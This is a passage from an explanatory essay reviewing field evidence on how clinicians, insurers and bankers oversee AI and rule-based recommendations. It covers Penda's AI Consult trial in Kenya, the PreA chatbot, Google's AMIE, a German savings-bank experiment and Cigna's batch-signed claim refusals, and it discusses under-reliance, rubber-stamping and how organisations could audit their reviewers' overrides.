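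A Kenyan research institute then led a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. Failures included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care and missed diagnoses.

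After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers found that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Before adjustment, failures were more common with the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

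A panel of Kenyan family physicians also judged the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and their treatment plans showed a similar improvement. Some of that improvement may be only in the written notes, since the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record. The trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

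### Good advice that clinicians did not take

The trial's most useful evidence on oversight is a review of 1,000 red alerts. The review panel rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's decision justified in only 284.

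These totals mean that at least 150 of the officers' 232 complete rejections were of good advice, even if they rejected all 82 pieces of neutral or bad advice. At least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved following only part of the advice or none, even if every full acceptance was a mistake. The main problem was under-reliance, whereas people in most of the laboratory experiments accepted too many wrong recommendations.

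One likely reason is that the officers had already committed themselves. Korom and colleagues describe an early design that checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. Penda moved the check earlier, but an officer may still dislike changing course in front of a patient, a pressure that is absent from vignettes.

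Some advice was also hard to act on. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), staff who had used an earlier version of the tool said it sometimes recommended medicines that were unavailable in Kenya or tests that clinics like theirs seldom did. The median visit in the trial lasted 11 minutes, so an officer who measured a missing temperature but did not retake the whole history might reasonably consider that enough, although the panel might disagree.

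Every red alert came with a reason, so the trial can't show whether the reasons made officers more or less likely to comply. A third group shown only the colour and suggested action would have tested that. The panel also reviewed only red alerts, so it did not count the times the model wrongly showed green, which might have led officers to stop looking.

During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool initially showed red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers who had it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning to practise better, but the officers may also have learned which details to type to avoid the pop-up.

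The tool can help in individual cases. In a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer named Njeri heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with the discovery. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri did not have to judge the model's reasoning because she could check the infant's heart with a stethoscope.

### Fifteen seconds with a referral report

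In China, many patients go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews such patients on a phone while they wait. It then writes the specialist a report containing the patient's history, suggested tests and treatment, and possible diagnoses. Its designers had it weigh evidence for and against each diagnosis, partly to stop doctors from fixing on the first one.

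The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or see a specialist as usual. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, compared with 4 seconds on the control report, which gave only age and sex. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes after patients used the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes in usual care.

Tao and colleagues were concerned that doctors might adopt the chatbot's conclusions. Using 876 notes, they trained a classifier to tell notes written after a PreA report from notes written without one. It scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. About two-thirds of the notes were PreA notes, so a coin toss would also score about 0.57. The researchers call the classifier's result "compelling evidence" that doctors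 did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

This result is good evidence against wholesale copying, because even a modest classifier should have detected the chatbot's long, orderly paragraphs if specialists had pasted them in. But the trial was designed to prevent this by having specialists read the report on the patient's phone, from which they could not paste into the hospital's system. Doctors might behave differently in a hospital that put the report next to the notes, with a button to insert it.

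The result also does not show that the specialists reviewed the reports carefully. A doctor who accepted the chatbot's diagnosis without question and typed it in three words would leave a note that looks like any other, and so would a doctor who ignored the report. The classifier looked for systematic differences between two sets of notes, and occasionally accepting a wrong diagnosis would not create one.

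In a separate comparison, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with the chatbot's in 66.7 per cent of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, outright disagreement ranged from 2.8 to 5.7 per cent, and in the remaining cases the specialist had written nothing to compare. The agreement could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that specialists deferred to it, or both. The trial did not collect specialists' opinions before they read the report, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. The disagreements would be the most informative cases for oversight, but the paper doesn't report who was right in them.

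Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the report was useful for decisions, and 63 of those named the suggested diagnoses as a valuable feature. If the suggestions influenced the specialists, the effect was too small or too well hidden for the classifier to detect.

### Supervising Google's AMIE

Google's researchers have tried two kinds of physician oversight for AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses. In one, a supervisor watches the conversation as it happens. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested this with patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. According to ReachMD, supervisors followed every conversation, had criteria set in advance for stepping in, and never needed to stop one.

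The study is better evidence about the chatbot's manners and safety in conversation than about the supervisors. Zero interventions could mean that all the conversations were safe or that supervisors missed a danger, and researchers can't plant dangerous errors in conversations with real patients to find out which. Watching one safe conversation after another is also the kind of dull job in which Sterz and colleagues expect attention to drift.

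The second kind of oversight comes after the conversation and is closer to a radiologist signing a report. Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a version of AMIE that collects the patient's history but may not give individual advice. It drafts a medical note, a list of diagnoses, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician then edits the drafts on a dedicated screen and sends the message. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports good results for this arrangement, but only in 60 simulated cases.

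When a physician edits an AI's draft message, the clinic could compare the draft with the final version and count how often the physician changed the diagnosis. Live supervision doesn't leave such a record. The next opportunity to collect these figures from real care is Google's nationwide US trial with the healthcare company Included Health, announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

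### A banker's name on the advice

The best field experiment in finance, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), tracked AI advice as it passed from the reviewer to the customer. The researchers ran it with one of Germany's largest savings banks in 2021. The AI was a neural network that used seven facts to predict whether a borrower would default on a personal loan. It was not a language model and gave no reasons, so the experiment tests human involvement without explanations.

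In the first stage, 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave a final recommendation to invest or not. They earned €10 for a correct answer on loans drawn at random. The final recommendations matched the AI's 70 per cent of the time and were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.23).

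These two figures can be used to estimate roughly how often the bankers were right when they disagreed with the AI. With only two options, one side must be right in each disagreement. The bankers disagreed with 30 of every 100 recommendations, and this lowered accuracy by three points, so they must have been right in 13 or 14 of those cases and the AI in 16 or 17. The bankers used their own judgement freely, but their objections were right slightly less than half the time.

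In the second stage, 130 customers each decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. Some received advice from the AI alone, while others received the bankers' most common recommendation, described as coming from a banker who had worked with AI. Each set of advice was right about seven of the ten loans. Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker was involved. On the four loans for which the advice was identical, they followed it 79 per cent of the time with a banker and 68 per cent without.

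A third group received the joint advice presented as the banker's alone, and followed it about as often as customers who knew an AI was involved. So customers do not seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI together would be more accurate than either alone. A later online experiment with 100 people suggested that emotional trust in the adviser explained the effect. The effect in the bank was also largest for the riskier loans, where customers may have wanted reassurance most.

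Yang and colleagues estimate that customers with a banker's advice received payoffs about 45 per cent higher. The estimate comes from the logarithm of each payoff plus one, which gives heavy losses a lot of weight. Suppose 20 of 100 investments end with nothing and the rest with €100, and better advice-taking cuts the 20 to 12. The average payoff rises from €80 to €88, or 10 per cent, but on the logarithmic measure the increase is about 45 per cent. Customers probably did gain, but their gain in euros could be much smaller than 45 per cent.

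Customers gained because the advice was good more often than not. The banker's involvement made them more willing to accept the advice but did not improve it. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust would have cost customers money if the model had been worse. A patient or loan applicant who hears that "a person has reviewed this" may likewise take the review as evidence of quality, whether or not the reviewer caught any errors.

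### Refusals signed in seconds

The clearest signs of reviewers approving a system's output without examining it come from US health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the insurer Cigna that flagged claims where the treatment did not match an accepted diagnosis. The company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

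The system matched codes by fixed rules and did not use a language model, so fluent arguments cannot explain why the doctors agreed with it. Cigna disputed the reporting, saying that the system was a simple sorting tool for speeding up payment and that it was applied after patients had been treated.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can open and read a patient's file that quickly, so the figure is strong evidence that the doctors did not examine most claims individually. A longer review time would be weaker evidence that they did, because a doctor can look at a screen for two minutes while thinking about something else. The specialists who used PreA took 15 seconds per report, which is enough to read a short summary but not to check it.

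If such a system also explained its outputs, the doctor could still sign in a second, but each file would now contain a paragraph of medical reasons above the doctor's name. An auditor or patient reading it later would find it harder to tell that nobody had thought about the case.

Appeals also provide evidence. Medicare Advantage insurers are private companies that cover people in the federal programme for older and disabled Americans. In 2023 they refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment, according to KFF, a US health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed.

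Of every 1,000 refusals, about 117 led to an appeal and 96 to a reversal, so the reversal rate of about four in five applies only to refusals that were appealed. If the other 883 were all correct, fewer than one refusal in ten was wrong. But some people don't appeal because they are ill or don't know they can, so the true figure could be much higher. Some reversals happen because the doctor sends a missing document, and in those cases the first reviewer may have decided correctly on the original file. The figures also cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

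Medicare introduced a similar arrangement in its traditional, publicly run insurance in January 2026, when its WISeR programme began in six states. Private contractors use AI and other technology to screen requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. This is a safeguard if the clinician reads the file, but requiring a doctor's signature would not have changed anything at Cigna, where doctors signed every refusal.

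The contractors' pay depends partly on how much spending they prevent, subject to adjustments for quality. This works against what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because a clinician who overturns the AI's proposed refusals costs the employer money. To judge whether the clinicians are exercising control, outsiders would need to know how long they spend on each request, how many proposed refusals they reject, and what happens on appeal.

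### What lenders say about their overrides

Interviews can reveal why people override a system, which a count of overrides can't. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, draws on interviews with 19 experts on German consumer credit, ten of whom worked for lenders. The lenders' software gives each loan application a green, yellow or red light. Advisers should reject red applications and generally approve green ones. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who decides largely independently.

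Bank staff are allowed to depart from the software's recommendation, and they described doing so with some pride. One adviser had a customer who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing a pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. In another case, a colleague arranged a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave.

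In both stories the adviser knew something that the software had no field for. Neither had found a flaw in the system's reasoning, and a fluent explanation of the red light ("the applicant has no current income") would have been accurate but useless. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, displayed reasoning partly displaced this kind of private knowledge. If banks add written reasons to their traffic lights, they should watch whether these exceptions become rarer.

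Staff also described overrides that harmed customers. One adviser recalled the credit department turning down a business because another company in its sector had once defaulted. People probably remember their successful overrides better than their failed ones, and the study has no counts of either.

Züger and colleagues were surprised by how much some staff overestimated the software. It followed fixed rules that the bank's managers had set, but people who used it every day called it AI. Someone who thinks the software has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to contradict what is actually a colleague's rule of thumb. The sentence "This score follows rules set by the credit department" would correct the mistake, and would probably help more than a list of the applicant's risk factors.

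The interviews also suggest that the employer influences overrides as much as the screen does. Züger and colleagues list bonuses, promotion and the bank's attitude to mistakes among the factors. An analyst who expects to be blamed for a bad loan after overriding a red light, but not after following a green one, has good reason to follow the lights. The professionals the European Commission interviewed similarly put their employer's rules above their own sense of fairness.

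### Explanations people like and explanations people use

Finance professionals want explanations, though not mainly for catching errors. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked 20 people, including executives, developers and regulators, to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, speed and cost. Most would only consider a system that was accurate and compliant. Ease of understanding then decided whether people would adopt it. The sample was small and mostly European, so the researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and did not analyze them statistically.

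One interviewee said explanations were mostly for the regulator, and used language models to put SHAP scores into words. Another showed SHAP charts to a business team, but the team couldn't follow them, so the interviewee had to turn the results into simple categories by hand. A third warned that a language model's explanation may have little to do with the actual input, and said someone has to keep checking it manually.

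Staff have little time for that checking. According to one participant, financial crime investigators must clear a case within one to three days. Customer service staff also have strict time limits. A professional in this position may sincerely ask for a full explanation but have time to read only its first line.

The first version of Penda's AI Consult, which worked only when a clinician pressed a button, offered a detailed analysis and a one-paragraph summary. The summary existed because clinicians had complained that the original answers were too long. Clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that the detailed version was better for learning and complex cases. But usage records show that they chose the summary in 61 per cent of 75,519 uses and the detailed version in 15 per cent. Most of the rest were requests for a treatment plan.

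Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the answers, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. Yet Korom and colleagues report that clinicians using this version often did not follow correct, usable advice. In their survey of the newer version's users, all respondents said it improved their care, and 75 per cent called the effect substantial. In the randomised trial, officers using almost the same tool fully followed one red alert in five.

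These answers may be sincere, since an officer can value a tool that catches one serious mistake a week and still dismiss most of its alerts.

### The figures that organisations rarely publish

Hospitals and banks seldom publish how often their reviewers override AI advice, and even less often how many of those overrides were right. Penda's trial is an exception, and the savings bank's figures allow a rough calculation. The German lenders have not published their override rates and may not record them.

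An organisation that checks its reviewers' overrides, but not the recommendations they accept, can still get a misleading picture of how many errors they catch. Suppose a bank's reviewers override 500 of 10,000 recommendations, and an audit of those overrides finds that 300 were right. If 4 per cent of the 9,500 accepted recommendations were wrong, the audit would miss those 380 errors, and the reviewers would have caught only 44 per cent of the total.

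The remedy is to have independent experts also judge a random sample of accepted recommendations, without telling them what the model or the reviewer decided. A sample of 500 from this bank would contain about 20 wrong acceptances, enough for a rough estimate. To learn whether the explanations were helping, the bank would also have to withhold them on a random share of files and compare results with and without them. The equivalent of the expert review at Penda would be to send the panel a batch of visits in which the model had shown green.
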